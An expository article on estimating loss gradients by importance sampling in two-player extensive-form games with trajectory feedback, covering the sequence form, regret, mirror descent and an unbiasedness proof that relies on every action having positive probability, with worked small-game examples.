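# Importance-sampling gradient estimates in extensive-form games with bandit feedback, and why every action needs positive probability

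## Games played on a tree and what each player sees

An extensive-form game is a model of players who act in turn, often without knowing everything that has happened before. Poker is the usual example, and *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) also lists bridge and the board game Scotland Yard. Someone who plays such a game many times can learn to play it well from their losses alone, but each round of play, or episode, shows them only one path through the game. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability with which the player's own choices led to it, so that rarely tried actions count for more when they occur. This correction fails if any action has probability zero.

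### Information sets and policies

The game is a tree. Play starts at the root, every move follows one branch, and at a leaf the game ends and the players receive their payoffs (or losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed). Some moves belong to chance, such as the deal of the cards. The model suits poker because of information sets, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1953. An information set is a group of game states that the player to move cannot tell apart. All the states in it belong to the same player and offer the same moves, and the player knows only which set they are in (von Stengel, 1999, *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*). A player who holds a pair of kings before any betting is in the same information set whether the opponent holds aces or nothing, so they have to bet with the same probability in both cases.

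Nearly all of the theory assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they saw or did. Therefore, only one sequence of a player's own observations and actions leads to each of their information sets, though the player may not know exactly where they are in the game.

A behavioral policy gives a probability for each action at every information set, and the player makes a new random draw at each set they reach. They could instead draw a complete plan before the game starts, with an action for every information set, and follow it. A mixed strategy is a distribution over such plans. Kuhn proved that the two methods are equally powerful when the player has perfect recall. For any mixed strategy, there is a behavioral policy that reaches every state with the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

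This equivalence fails for players with imperfect recall. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a player cannot distinguish two states on the same path and so must use the same probability x at both. Their expected payoff is x² + 4x(1 − x). A player with perfect recall never reaches the same information set twice in one episode, so their expected payoff contains no squared probabilities.

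The games here have two players and are zero-sum, meaning that what one player loses, the other gains. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Because the game is zero-sum, each player's equilibrium policy also minimizes that player's expected loss against the worst-case opponent.

### A small game

The following game is small enough to work out by hand. The player starts at information set x1 and chooses L or R. R ends the game with a loss of 0.5. After L, the opponent sends signal u with probability 0.6 or v with probability 0.4. Signal u leads to information set x2 and v leads to x3. At either one, the player picks l or r and the game ends. The losses at x2 are 1 for l and 0.25 for r, and the losses at x3 are 0 for l and 1 for r.

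Suppose the player's current policy is to choose L with probability 0.5, l at x2 with probability 0.2, and l at x3 with probability 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.47. Half of the episodes end at R, which contributes 0.25. The other half go through L, where the average loss is 0.4 after u and 0.5 after v, so they contribute 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.22.

The player could do better. Against these signal probabilities, the player should always choose L, then r at x2 and l at x3, for an expected loss of only 0.15. The opponent could also do better, since always sending u would raise the improved player's expected loss to 0.25. The improved policy and "always u" form an equilibrium.

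### The sequence form

The expected loss is not linear in the behavioral policy because it contains products of probabilities. To suffer the loss for r at x2, the player must choose L and then r, so the probabilities of the two choices multiply. In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) point to this as one of the first differences from a matrix game, where each player acts once and the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities.

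Averaging two policies shows how much trouble this causes. Policy A always plays L, then r at x2 and l at x3; its expected loss is 0.15. Policy B always plays R, and its unused instructions are l at x2 and r at x3; its expected loss is 0.5. A player who tosses a fair coin between A and B loses 0.325 on average. If the player instead averages the probabilities at each information set, every action gets probability one half and the expected loss rises to about 0.54, which is worse than either policy. The loss rises because the averaged policy sometimes follows B's bad instructions at x2 and x3, which B itself never uses, in the part of the game where A does well.

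The sequence form avoids this. A sequence (x,a) is an information set x together with an action a available there. With perfect recall, a sequence also determines all the player's earlier choices, so we can assign it a single number, the product of the player's own action probabilities along the path to it, including the probability of a. The vector of these numbers is the sequence-form policy. For the policy in the example, the vector is as follows.

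| Sequence | Own probabilities multiplied | Entry | Loss if the game ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, L) | 0.5 | 0.5 | the game goes on |
| (x1, R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (x2, l) | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (x2, r) | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| (x3, l) | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (x3, r) | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The entries add up to 2, so they are not a probability distribution over outcomes. Each entry is a product of the player's own choice probabilities and leaves out the probability of the signal, which the opponent chooses. The entry for (x2, r) is 0.4, but the player reaches x2 and plays r with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, where 0.6 is the probability that the opponent chooses the signal leading to x2.

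A vector has to meet two conditions to be a sequence-form policy. Write μ(x,a) for the entry of sequence (x,a).

- No entry is negative.
- At each information set x, the entries μ(x,a) over all actions a add up to the entry of the sequence that leads to x, or to 1 if the player has not acted before x.

In the example, the entries for L and R add up to 1. The two entries at x2 add up to 0.5, the entry for L, and so do the two at x3. Both sets get the full 0.5 because the player's choice of L can lead to either one.

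Dividing each entry by the entry above it recovers the behavioral policy, so the probability of r at x2 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the entry above is zero, the division is undefined, but the player never reaches that information set, and von Stengel notes that any probabilities will do there.

Bai and colleagues write the probability of reaching a given state and taking given actions there as a product of three factors: one from chance, one from the player's sequence-form policy and one from the opponent's. With chance and the opponent's policy fixed, each possible loss is multiplied by exactly one entry of the player's vector, so the expected loss is a weighted sum of those entries and therefore linear in the vector. The vector of weights is the loss gradient, which the player will want to estimate. Because the loss is linear, averaging A and B in sequence form gives the same expected loss as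 the coin toss, 0.325. The average has entries of 0.5 each for L, R, (x2, r) and (x3, l).

The other advantage is that the number of sequences grows more slowly with the size of the game than the number of plans. If the opponent has ten signals instead of two, each leading to its own information set with two actions, the player has 1,025 plans, even counting all those that start with R as one, but only 22 sequences. Von Stengel (1996), who named the method in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, describes the gain in the abstract as linear rather than exponential complexity.

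Romanovsky (also spelled Romanovskii) already had the idea for zero-sum games in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, a 1962 note in a Soviet journal. By von Stengel's account, English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Selten defined such strategy spaces in 1988, but not for computation. Koller and Megiddo used the constraints for one of the two players in 1992, and von Stengel used them for both in a 1996 paper. The same year, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended the computation to games that are not zero-sum. For zero-sum games, the result is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, whose size is proportional to that of the game tree.

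### What the player sees after an episode

The linear program requires the whole game to be written down in advance. A learner may have much less information, and how much it has matters a great deal. Suppose that in one episode the player chooses L, arrives at x2, chooses r and loses 0.25.

With full feedback, the player learns the entire loss gradient after each episode and can calculate the loss any other policy would have incurred in that episode. Counterfactual regret minimization, the family of methods behind several superhuman poker programs, relies on this kind of information. Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm (2021), in *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games*, consider full feedback a reasonable assumption when a program plays against itself to compute an equilibrium, but a limiting one when it has to learn against a real opponent, who will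 not reveal what they would have done if the game had gone differently.

Such a player would normally have trajectory feedback. They see their own information sets, actions and losses along the path, which in the example are x1, L, x2, r and 0.25. They do not learn what loss they would have had after R, or after l at x2, or anything about x3. They also do not see the opponent's information sets or the true state of the game, though they may infer something about them. In the example, the player can tell from x2 that the signal was u, but a poker player who folds usually never finds out what the other player held.

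Total-loss feedback gives the player even less information. The player submits a complete plan, say L with r at x2 and l at x3, and receives a single number for it. If that number is 0.25, the player has no other information about whether the signal was u or v. Farina and colleagues name cases where this kind of feedback fits, such as when somebody evaluates the plan only later or when the environment withholds the path for privacy, though it seems artificial for a card game.

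Papers use "bandit feedback" for both trajectory feedback and total-loss feedback. The term comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where a gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. The two kinds of feedback are the same in a game with a single decision, where the action and its loss are the whole path, but they differ on a tree. Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm use "bandit" to mean total-loss feedback, and they describe the version in which the player sees the path as a different and easier problem. Bai and colleagues use it to mean trajectory feedback, as do Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026) in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game*, with their "extensive-form bandit problem".

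Farina and Sandholm (2021) tried to clarify the terminology in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* by coining "interactive bandit" for the case where the player sees the path. Another current term is "trajectory feedback", which *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) uses for an observer who sees only the actions on the path the players took.

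A player with trajectory feedback also knows the total loss, so they can use any method for total-loss feedback, but such methods don't use the path. Seeing the path can make up for not knowing the tree. Farina and Sandholm built a learning method for a player who discovers information sets only on reaching them for the first time, and they knew of no method with a comparable guarantee for total-loss feedback. Pasteris and colleagues assume the learner knows the tree from the start, though not necessarily the losses at its leaves.

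### What the opponent may react to

Learning from one path per episode also requires a limit on what the opponent can react to. When deciding how to play an episode, the opponent may use everything that happened in earlier episodes, but may not react to the player's random draws in the current one, except through moves in the game. Farina (2024) states in the lecture notes *Learning in games* that the environment can adapt, but must set the losses before the learner draws a strategy.

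Suppose a player has two actions, and the opponent sets the losses after seeing which one the player drew. The opponent assigns a loss of 1 to that action and 0 to the other, so the player loses 1 in every episode. In hindsight, though, always playing one of the two actions would appear to give a loss of 1 in at most half of the episodes. No learning algorithm can close this gap, and the observed losses give no information about the other action's loss.

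The exception for moves within the game is consistent with the example, where the opponent sends a signal only after seeing L, because the opponent's policy for the episode already includes what to do after L, just as the player's policy includes what to do at x2. In Farina and Sandholm's explicit version, the environment secretly chooses a signal for every point where it might have to give one and a payoff for every leaf before the player acts. The episode then reveals only the choices on the path. An opponent can therefore bluff, answer a raise or punish a mistake within the rules of the game.

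Papers differ on how much the opponent may know beyond that. Bai and colleagues let the opponent know all the probabilities in the player's current policy, as long as the opponent picks their own policy before the episode starts. Pasteris and colleagues assume an oblivious opponent, whose behavior in every episode is fixed before the first one. This assumption is restrictive when two learners play each other to find an equilibrium, because each responds to the past. With full feedback, efficient methods keep regret low even when the environment picks the losses after seeing the player's decision, which in that setting can be the list of probabilities itself rather than a single draw from it.

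### Regret, exploitability and mirror descent

A player's regret is their total loss over T episodes minus the total loss that the best fixed policy in hindsight would have had against the same opponent policies. If both players in the example keep their policies throughout, the expected regret is 0.47 − 0.15 = 0.32 per episode, or 32 after a hundred episodes. A player learns successfully if regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per episode goes to zero. The typical good rate is the square root of T.

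Since the player draws actions at random, regret is itself random, and Farina ranks the guarantees about it by strength. The weakest kind bounds pseudoregret, which compares the player with the one policy that does best on average over all the random draws. The next bounds expected regret, which is averaged over runs after choosing the best comparison policy for each run. The strongest kind bounds regret in all but a small fraction of runs. The distinction matters because low pseudoregret is not enough in general to conclude that the players approach an equilibrium.

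The exploitability gap measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's policy stays fixed, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the example, the player could lower the expected loss from 0.47 to 0.15, a gain of 0.32. The opponent could raise it from 0.47 to 0.5, a gain of 0.03, by always sending v, because the player does worse at x3 than at x2. The gap is therefore 0.35.

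If two learners play each other for T episodes, the gap of their average policies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T, a standard result that Bai and colleagues restate. Regret of order √T therefore gives a gap of order 1/√T. The policies must be averaged in the sequence form, for the reason that policies A and B showed. The result covers only the average policy, so the last iterate, the policy played in the latest episode, may still be far from equilibrium.

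Online mirror descent is one of the main learning rules that achieve such regret. Let w be the player's current sequence-form policy and g the loss gradient. The next policy is the w′ that minimizes

D(w′, w) + η⟨g, w′⟩

over all sequence-form policies. The second term is the loss that w′ would have had in the last episode, multiplied by a learning rate η, and it pulls the policy towards whatever would have done better. The first term penalizes large moves. It comes from a convex function Ψ, the regularizer, through the formula D(w′, w) = Ψ(w′) − Ψ(w) − ⟨∇Ψ(w), w′ − w⟩, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. It measures how far Ψ at w′ lies above the straight-line approximation made at w. If Ψ is half the squared length of the vector, and one ignores the constraints, the rule reduces to ordinary gradient descent: subtract η times g from w. Other regularizers treat small probabilities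 quite differently. All of them need a g to work with, and a player with trajectory feedback has to estimate it from the one path they saw.

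## The gradient each player needs

To find the entries of the loss gradient g, start from the probability that play reaches a state s and that the player then chooses a while the opponent chooses b. If s belongs to the player's information set x and the opponent's information set y, this probability is

p(s) · μ(x,a) · ν(y,b).

Here p(s) is the product of the probabilities of all chance moves on the way to s, and ν is the opponent's sequence-form policy. Both players act at every step in this formula. In a game with alternating moves, the player whose turn it is not has a single dummy action, which they take with probability 1.

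### Collecting the terms

The expected loss is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the loss ℓ(s,a,b) that the player suffers at that point. The player cannot tell the states in x apart, so the factor μ(x,a) is the same for all of them. Kozuno, Ménard and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, therefore group the terms by (x,a) and take μ(x,a) outside. What remains inside is the gradient entry,

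g(x,a) = Σ p(s) · ν(y,b) · ℓ(s,a,b),

where the sum runs over all states s in x and all the opponent's actions b, and y is the opponent's information set at s. The expected loss is the inner product ⟨μ, g⟩, that is, the sum of μ(x,a) · g(x,a) over all sequences.

The small game has no chance moves, and each of the player's information sets contains one state, so each entry is the opponent's probability times the loss.

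| Sequence | Opponent's probability | Loss | Gradient entry | Player's entry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, L) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x1, R) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (x2, l) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| (x2, r) | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| (x3, l) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (x3, r) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The products add up to 0.47, the expected loss from before.

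Someone who knows the whole game and the opponent's policy can compute the gradient g in one pass through the tree. The textbook *AI, Games, and Markets* arranges the payoffs in a matrix with a row for each of the player's sequences and a column for each of the opponent's. Each leaf's payoff goes in the cell for the last sequence each player used before reaching it, and the other cells are zero. The gradient is this matrix times the opponent's sequence-form policy.

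### What an entry means

*Learning in extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) informally describes the gradient as having one entry per action, which shows whether the "probability flow" through that action scores well or poorly. The entry for (x,a) is the loss at (x,a), weighted by how often chance and the opponent would lead there if the player did everything possible to reach it.

For example, an information set might contain two states, one where the opponent has a strong hand and one where the opponent has a weak hand. The player holds a pair of kings and the opponent has just bet. The deal gives the opponent a strong hand with probability 0.3 and a weak one with probability 0.7. The opponent bets every strong hand and bluffs with a fifth of the weak ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss from calling is 1 against a strong hand and 0 against a weak one, and the loss from folding is 0.5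 against either. The gradient entry for calling is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.3, and the entry for folding is (0.3 + 0.14) × 0.5 = 0.22.

Dividing both entries by 0.44, the probability of facing a bet, gives average losses after a bet of about 0.68 for calling and 0.5 for folding, so the player should fold. The player's own earlier choices don't affect this comparison, because under perfect recall they multiply the probabilities of both states by the same number. They don't affect the gradient either, because the formula for g doesn't contain μ.

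The opponent's policy does affect the gradient. If the opponent in the small game switches to always sending u, the entry for (x3, r) falls from 0.4 to 0, although the loss there is still 1. A zero entry can therefore mean either that an action has zero loss or that the others' play keeps the player from reaching the point where it is available. Each entry is a probability times an average loss, so it stays between 0 and 1 if the losses do, as Kozuno and colleagues prove.

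The zero for L covers only losses that arise at that sequence, and L leads to losses further down the tree. To compare L with R, the player needs the value of what follows, which *AI, Games, and Markets* defines for each information set by assuming that the player has played to reach it. With the current policy, the value is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24 at x2 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at x3, so the total loss is 0.44 for L and 0.5 for R. Counterfactual regret minimization gives these totals to a separate learner at each information set. Unlike the gradient, these totals depend on the player's own plans for x2 and x3.

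Still, the gradient contains everything the player needs to find a best response. The player can work up from the bottom of the tree. The smaller entry is 0.15 at x2 and 0 at x3, so the expected loss from L can be as low as 0.15. This is less than 0.5 and matches the best expected loss found earlier.

### Different vectors, same expected loss

Which vector we call "the" gradient is a convention, because more than one gives the right expected loss. Suppose the player now incurs an immediate loss of 0.1 for choosing L, on top of whatever follows. We can record this loss when it occurs or add it to the loss at the end of the path.

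| Sequence | Losses booked step by step | Total booked at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, L) | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (x1, R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x2, l) | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| (x2, r) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| (x3, l) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (x3, r) | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Both vectors give an expected loss of 0.52 for the current policy, and they agree for every other policy. In any policy, the entries at x2 add up to μ(x1,L), and so do the entries at x3. The inner product of any policy with the last column is therefore (−0.1 + 0.06 + 0.04) · μ(x1,L), which is zero.

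Both conventions are in use. Kozuno et al. and Bai et al. assign losses step by step, whereas Farina and Sandholm assign the whole payoff to the last sequence. The gradient is unique only after one chooses where to assign the payoff, although Farina and Sandholm call theirs the "(unique)" vector that gives the right payoff for every policy.

The gradient can vary even more than this without affecting regret. Bai and colleagues write regret as a sum of inner products between gradients and differences of policies, so adding a vector to a gradient changes nothing if the vector has the same inner product with every policy, even if that inner product isn't zero. In the example, the six entries of a policy must satisfy three equations, one per information set, so policies can differ in only three dimensions. The gradient can move in the remaining three dimensions without changing any comparison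 between policies. For instance, adding the same number to the gradient's entries for L and R raises the expected loss of every policy by that number. For total-loss feedback, Farina and colleagues require an estimate to be unbiased only up to such a shift.

These shifts don't change the policy that mirror descent chooses either, because each shift adds the same constant to the objective for every candidate policy. Jin, Huang and Luo (2021), in *The best of both worlds*, used this for a single learner in a Markov decision process, where the learner sees the state and the transition rules are fixed. Their learning rule is follow the regularized leader, a close relative of mirror descent that minimizes the total estimated loss so far plus a regularizer. They analyze it as if the learner had received shifted losses, which are less variable, even though the learner never computes the shift.

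Their shift replaces each loss with an advantage, which is the loss from an action, including what follows, minus the average loss at that point under the current policy. In the original example, without the extra 0.1, the advantages are −0.03 for L and 0.03 for R, 0.36 for l and −0.09 for r at x2, and −0.2 for l and 0.2 for r at x3. The inner product of these advantages with any policy is that policy's expected loss minus 0.47. For the best response, this is −0.03 − 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.32, so switching to it would reduce the player's expected loss by exactly 0.32.

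### Both players at once

The opponent also has a gradient, with one entry for each of their own sequences. In the example, the entry for u is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the entry for v is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Neither entry includes the 0.25 that R contributes to the expected loss, because the opponent's choice doesn't affect it. The opponent wants the loss to be high, so they should shift probability towards v.

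The pseudo-gradient combines the two directions in one vector. Write M for the matrix of losses, with chance probabilities included, and z = (μ, ν) for the pair of policies. In its plainest form, the pseudo-gradient is

F(z) = (Mν, −Mᵀμ).

The minus sign turns the opponent's problem into a minimization, so both players can use the same learning rule. The exploitability gap is the largest value of ⟨F(z), z − z′⟩ over all pairs of policies z′. In the example, the player's half contributes 0.32 and the opponent's half contributes −0.2 × (0.6 − 0) − 0.25 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.03, so the gap is again 0.35.

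An operator F is monotone if

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0

for every two pairs z and z′. For a zero-sum game the left side is always exactly zero, because the player's half is (μ − μ′)ᵀM(ν − ν′) and the opponent's half is the same number with a minus sign. In games where the players share an interest, it can be negative. If both want the product of their two numbers to be large, for example, they can settle on two large positive numbers or two large negative ones, and small differences at the start decide which.

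In their 2026 paper on the log-barrier, Fiegel and colleagues treat monotonicity as the reason zero-sum games are solvable, but add that convergence of the last iterate does not follow easily. For example, suppose one player chooses x and the other y, both between −1 and 1, and the loss is xy. The equilibrium is (0, 0), and the pseudo-gradient (y, −x) is always perpendicular to the line from the current point to the equilibrium. A small step against it therefore moves the players around the equilibrium and slightly further away.

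### The maximizing player

The maximizing player could use the negative gradient, but many papers instead replace each loss ℓ with 1 − ℓ, so that this player's losses also lie between 0 and 1. Non-negative losses are useful in proofs. For example, the mirror descent bound of Farina and colleagues holds only for non-negative loss estimates.

In a matrix game, this replacement turns the gradient into 1 minus the gradient, entry by entry. For trees, the 2026 paper by Fiegel and colleagues gives the target as H minus the gradient, where H is the number of steps in an episode. However, the paper's estimate for the maximizing player does not average to H minus the gradient. That estimate is (1 − ℓ) / ν(y,b) for each information set y and action b on the path, and zero elsewhere.

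Let q(y) be the probability that chance and the other player allow play to reach y. The maximizing player reaches y and picks b with probability q(y) · ν(y,b). Dividing by ν(y,b) cancels the maximizing player's own contribution, so the estimate's expected value is q(y) times the mean of 1 − ℓ at (y,b), which equals q(y) minus the gradient entry. Kozuno and colleagues and Bai and colleagues define the maximizing player's loss this way from the start, with 1 minus the reward inside the sum.

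The shift q drops out of regret, the exploitability gap and the monotonicity condition, even though it varies between information sets and changes with the other player's policy. This is because the products q(y) · ν(y,b) add up to 1 at each step, and so to H over the whole episode, whatever ν is. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* that these products form a probability distribution at each depth of the tree, since the player is at exactly one information set and takes exactly one action at each step.

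A constant H in every entry can make the player prefer the wrong policy, because the entries of different policies in a tree can have different sums. Suppose the roles in the small game are reversed, so that the player at x1 wants the number at the end to be high. The best plan is L, then l at x2 and r at x3, which earns 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 on average, while R earns 0.5. A dummy step with a payoff of 0 follows R, so that every episode lasts two steps. With q minus the gradient as the loss vector, the plan with L has a loss of 2 − 1 = 1 and R has a loss of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the player correctly prefers L.

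If we instead put H = 2 in every entry, the plan with L has a loss of 6 − 1 = 5, because it has three entries equal to 1, at x1, x2 and x3. The plan with R and its dummy step has only two such entries, so its loss is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The player would choose R merely because L leads to more information sets. The algorithm in the 2026 paper avoids this mistake because it uses the estimate, not the printed target.

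The dummy step is also necessary. Without it, R would have a loss of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the replacement, and the player would again prefer R to L, this time because R ends the game sooner.

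## The importance-sampling estimator and why it is unbiased

A player with trajectory feedback has to estimate every entry of the gradient from a single path. The method for doing this comes from games with a single decision, where the gradient is the list of losses, one for each action.

### One decision

Suppose a gambler picks the red slot machine with probability 0.8 and the blue one with probability 0.2. In this round, the loss would be 0.3 on red and 0.6 on blue, but the gambler sees only the loss on the machine they pick. If they record that loss and a zero for the other machine, the entry for red averages 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the entry for blue averages 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Blue looks better than red even though its loss is twice as large, because the gambler picks it less often.

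To correct for this, the gambler divides the observed loss by the probability of picking that machine. After picking red, they write 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for red, and after picking blue, they write 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for blue. The other machine still gets a zero. Red's entry now averages 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 and blue's averages 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which are the true losses.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, used this estimate in Exp3, an algorithm that gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated total reward. Their one-line proof is that, for an action with probability p and reward x, the estimate is x/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its mean is p · (x/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = x. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the version for losses and describes the result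 as "imaginary full information feedback". In a single episode, the zero makes an untried action look perfect when estimating losses and worthless when estimating rewards, but the estimate is correct on average in both cases.

The average is over the player's random draw in the current episode, given everything that happened earlier. The estimate is therefore correct on average for each episode's losses, even if they change every time, whereas a running average for each machine would be reliable only if the losses stayed the same. The environment must fix the losses before the draw, as Farina requires, because otherwise the unchosen action would have no definite loss for the estimate to match.

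### The estimate on a tree

On a tree, the player makes the same correction at every step of the path. For each sequence (x,a), the estimate is

ĝ(x,a) = ℓ / μ(x,a) if the player reaches x and chooses a, and 0 otherwise,

where ℓ is the loss at that step. The divisor is the entry of the sequence-form policy, so it includes the player's earlier choices as well as the probability of a at x. In the small game, a player who sees L, u, l and a loss of 1 divides by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and gets 10. Dividing only by 0.2, the probability of l at x2, would give 5. This path has probability 0.06, so the entry would average 0.3, half the correct value of 0.6, because the player chooses L only half the time.

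The numerator at each step should be that step's own loss. Fiegel and colleagues omit the step number from the loss when they define the estimate, but their algorithm divides each step's own loss by the entry for that step. Using the episode's total loss at every step would count the same loss several times. In the small game, the entry for L would then average 0.44 instead of 0, and the estimated loss of the current policy would average 0.69 instead of 0.47.

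To prove that the estimate is unbiased, fix a sequence (x,a) and add up the possible values of ĝ(x,a), each multiplied by its probability. Paths that miss (x,a) contribute zero. The others pass through some state s in x, with the player choosing a and the opponent choosing some action b. This gives

E[ĝ(x,a)] = Σ P(s,a,b) · ℓ(s,a,b) / μ(x,a).

Writing P(s,a,b) as the product of its three factors gives

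E[ĝ(x,a)] = Σ p(s) · μ(x,a) · ν(y,b) · ℓ(s,a,b) / μ(x,a).

The player's own probability now cancels, **which requires μ(x,a) to be positive**:

E[ĝ(x,a)] = Σ p(s) · ν(y,b) · ℓ(s,a,b).

The right side is the definition of the gradient entry g(x,a), which completes the proof. If the losses are random, ℓ(s,a,b) stands for the mean loss and the rest of the proof stays the same. The cancellation is the only step that can fail, and *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) points out that in matrix games the estimate is unbiased only for actions the policy uses.

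Since μ(x,a) is the same for every state in x, the player can compute the divisor without knowing which one they are in.

The small game has only five paths, so we can check the result by listing them all.

| Path | Probability | Loss | Divisor | Nonzero estimate | Probability × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 at (x1, R) | 0.5 |
| L, u, l | 0.06 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 at (x2, l) | 0.6 |
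| L, u, r | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.625 at (x2, r) | 0.15 |
| L, v, l | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | none | 0 |
| L, v, r | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 at (x3, r) | 0.4 |

The probabilities add up to 1, and the last column matches the earlier gradient entries. The entry for L is zero on every path because no loss arises at L. No single estimate is close to the gradient. After L, u, l, for instance, the player records a 10 and five zeros, although no true entry can exceed 1. The effect of this noise is a separate question from bias.

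Because expected loss is linear in the sequence-form policy, the player can also estimate any other policy's loss without bias by taking that policy's inner product with ĝ. The best response, which plays L, then r at x2 and l at x3, has an estimated loss of 0.625 after the path L, u, r and 0 after every other path. The average is 0.24 × 0.625 = 0.15, which equals its true expected loss.

For the policy the player used, the estimate is exact in every episode. Each step contributes μ(x,a) · ℓ / μ(x,a) = ℓ, so the inner product is the loss the player suffered in that episode. Auer and colleagues use the one-decision version of this identity in their regret proof.

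### No model of the game or the opponent

The probabilities of chance and the opponent appear in the proof but not in the estimate. They already affect how often each loss occurs in play, so the player doesn't have to weight losses by them. The player only has to keep a running product of their own action probabilities.

In the poker hand from the previous section, the player holds a pair of kings, faces a bet, and now calls with probability 0.25 and folds with probability 0.75. Calling against a strong hand has a loss of 1, so the estimate is 1 / 0.25 = 4. This outcome has probability 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, so it contributes 0.075 × 4 = 0.3 to the average, which is the true entry for calling. Folding has a loss of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. The player folds here with probability 0.44 × 0.75 = 0.33, so the average is 0.22, the true entry for folding. A player who folds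 never sees the opponent's cards, but doesn't need them to compute the estimate.

The player also doesn't need to know the tree. All entries outside the path are zero, including those for information sets the player has never encountered, so the player computes nothing for them. This lets Farina and Sandholm build their learning method for a tree that the player discovers during play.

The opponent can estimate their own gradient from the same episode, dividing by their own probabilities. After u, they divide the player's loss by 0.6. The paths L, u, l and L, u, r then contribute 0.06 × 1 / 0.6 = 0.1 and 0.24 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.1, which add up to the correct entry of 0.2. After v, the only path with a loss contributes 0.1 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The player's probability of choosing L appears nowhere in these divisions, so neither player has to reveal a policy to the other. (The replacement of ℓ by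 1 − ℓ for the maximizing player changes the numbers but not the divisors.)

The proof does not require the game to be zero-sum. A bonus for sending u might change how often the opponent sends it, but the player's estimate would still be unbiased whatever policy the opponent used. With more opponents, ν(y,b) becomes the combined probability of all their choices. *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (2026) treats all the opponents, along with chance, as a single unknown "environment". Farina and Sandholm also apply their method to coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution concept for games with many players. The zero-sum assumption is needed only to conclude from low regret that the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium.

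### Putting the whole loss at the end

Farina and Sandholm, who book the whole payoff at the last sequence, use a matching version of the estimate. They divide the total payoff by the player's probability of that sequence and put the result in its entry. All other entries are zero, including those for earlier steps. In terms of losses, if σ is the last sequence,

ĝ(σ) = total loss / μ(σ).

The step-by-step and end-of-path versions are identical in the small game because losses arise only at the end. They differ in the earlier variant, where choosing L carries an immediate loss of 0.1. After the path L, u, l, the step-by-step version has 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 in the entry for L and 1 / 0.1 = 10 in the entry for (x2, l). In the end-of-path version, the only nonzero entry is 1.1 / 0.1 = 11 for (x2, l). Averaged over all paths, each version matches the gradient for its own way of assigning losses.

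The end-of-path version needs only a single payoff at the end of the game, which is often all a card game provides. But it divides the early loss of 0.1 by the small probability of the whole path, while the step-by-step version divides it by 0.5.

Farina and Sandholm prove a slightly stronger result than the one above: the estimate is unbiased for the gradient given the particular signals that the environment has secretly chosen for the episode. If the environment has chosen u, this gradient has entries of 1 for (x2, l), 0.25 for (x2, r) and 0 for both actions at x3. The player reaches (x2, l) with probability 0.1 and then records 10, so the estimate of that entry averages 1. If the environment has chosen v, the entry for (x2, l) is 0, and so is the estimate. Averaging over the two signals gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, as before. Because the result holds for each fixed choice of signals,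 the estimate is unbiased even when the opponent picks a plan for each episode instead of following a random policy.

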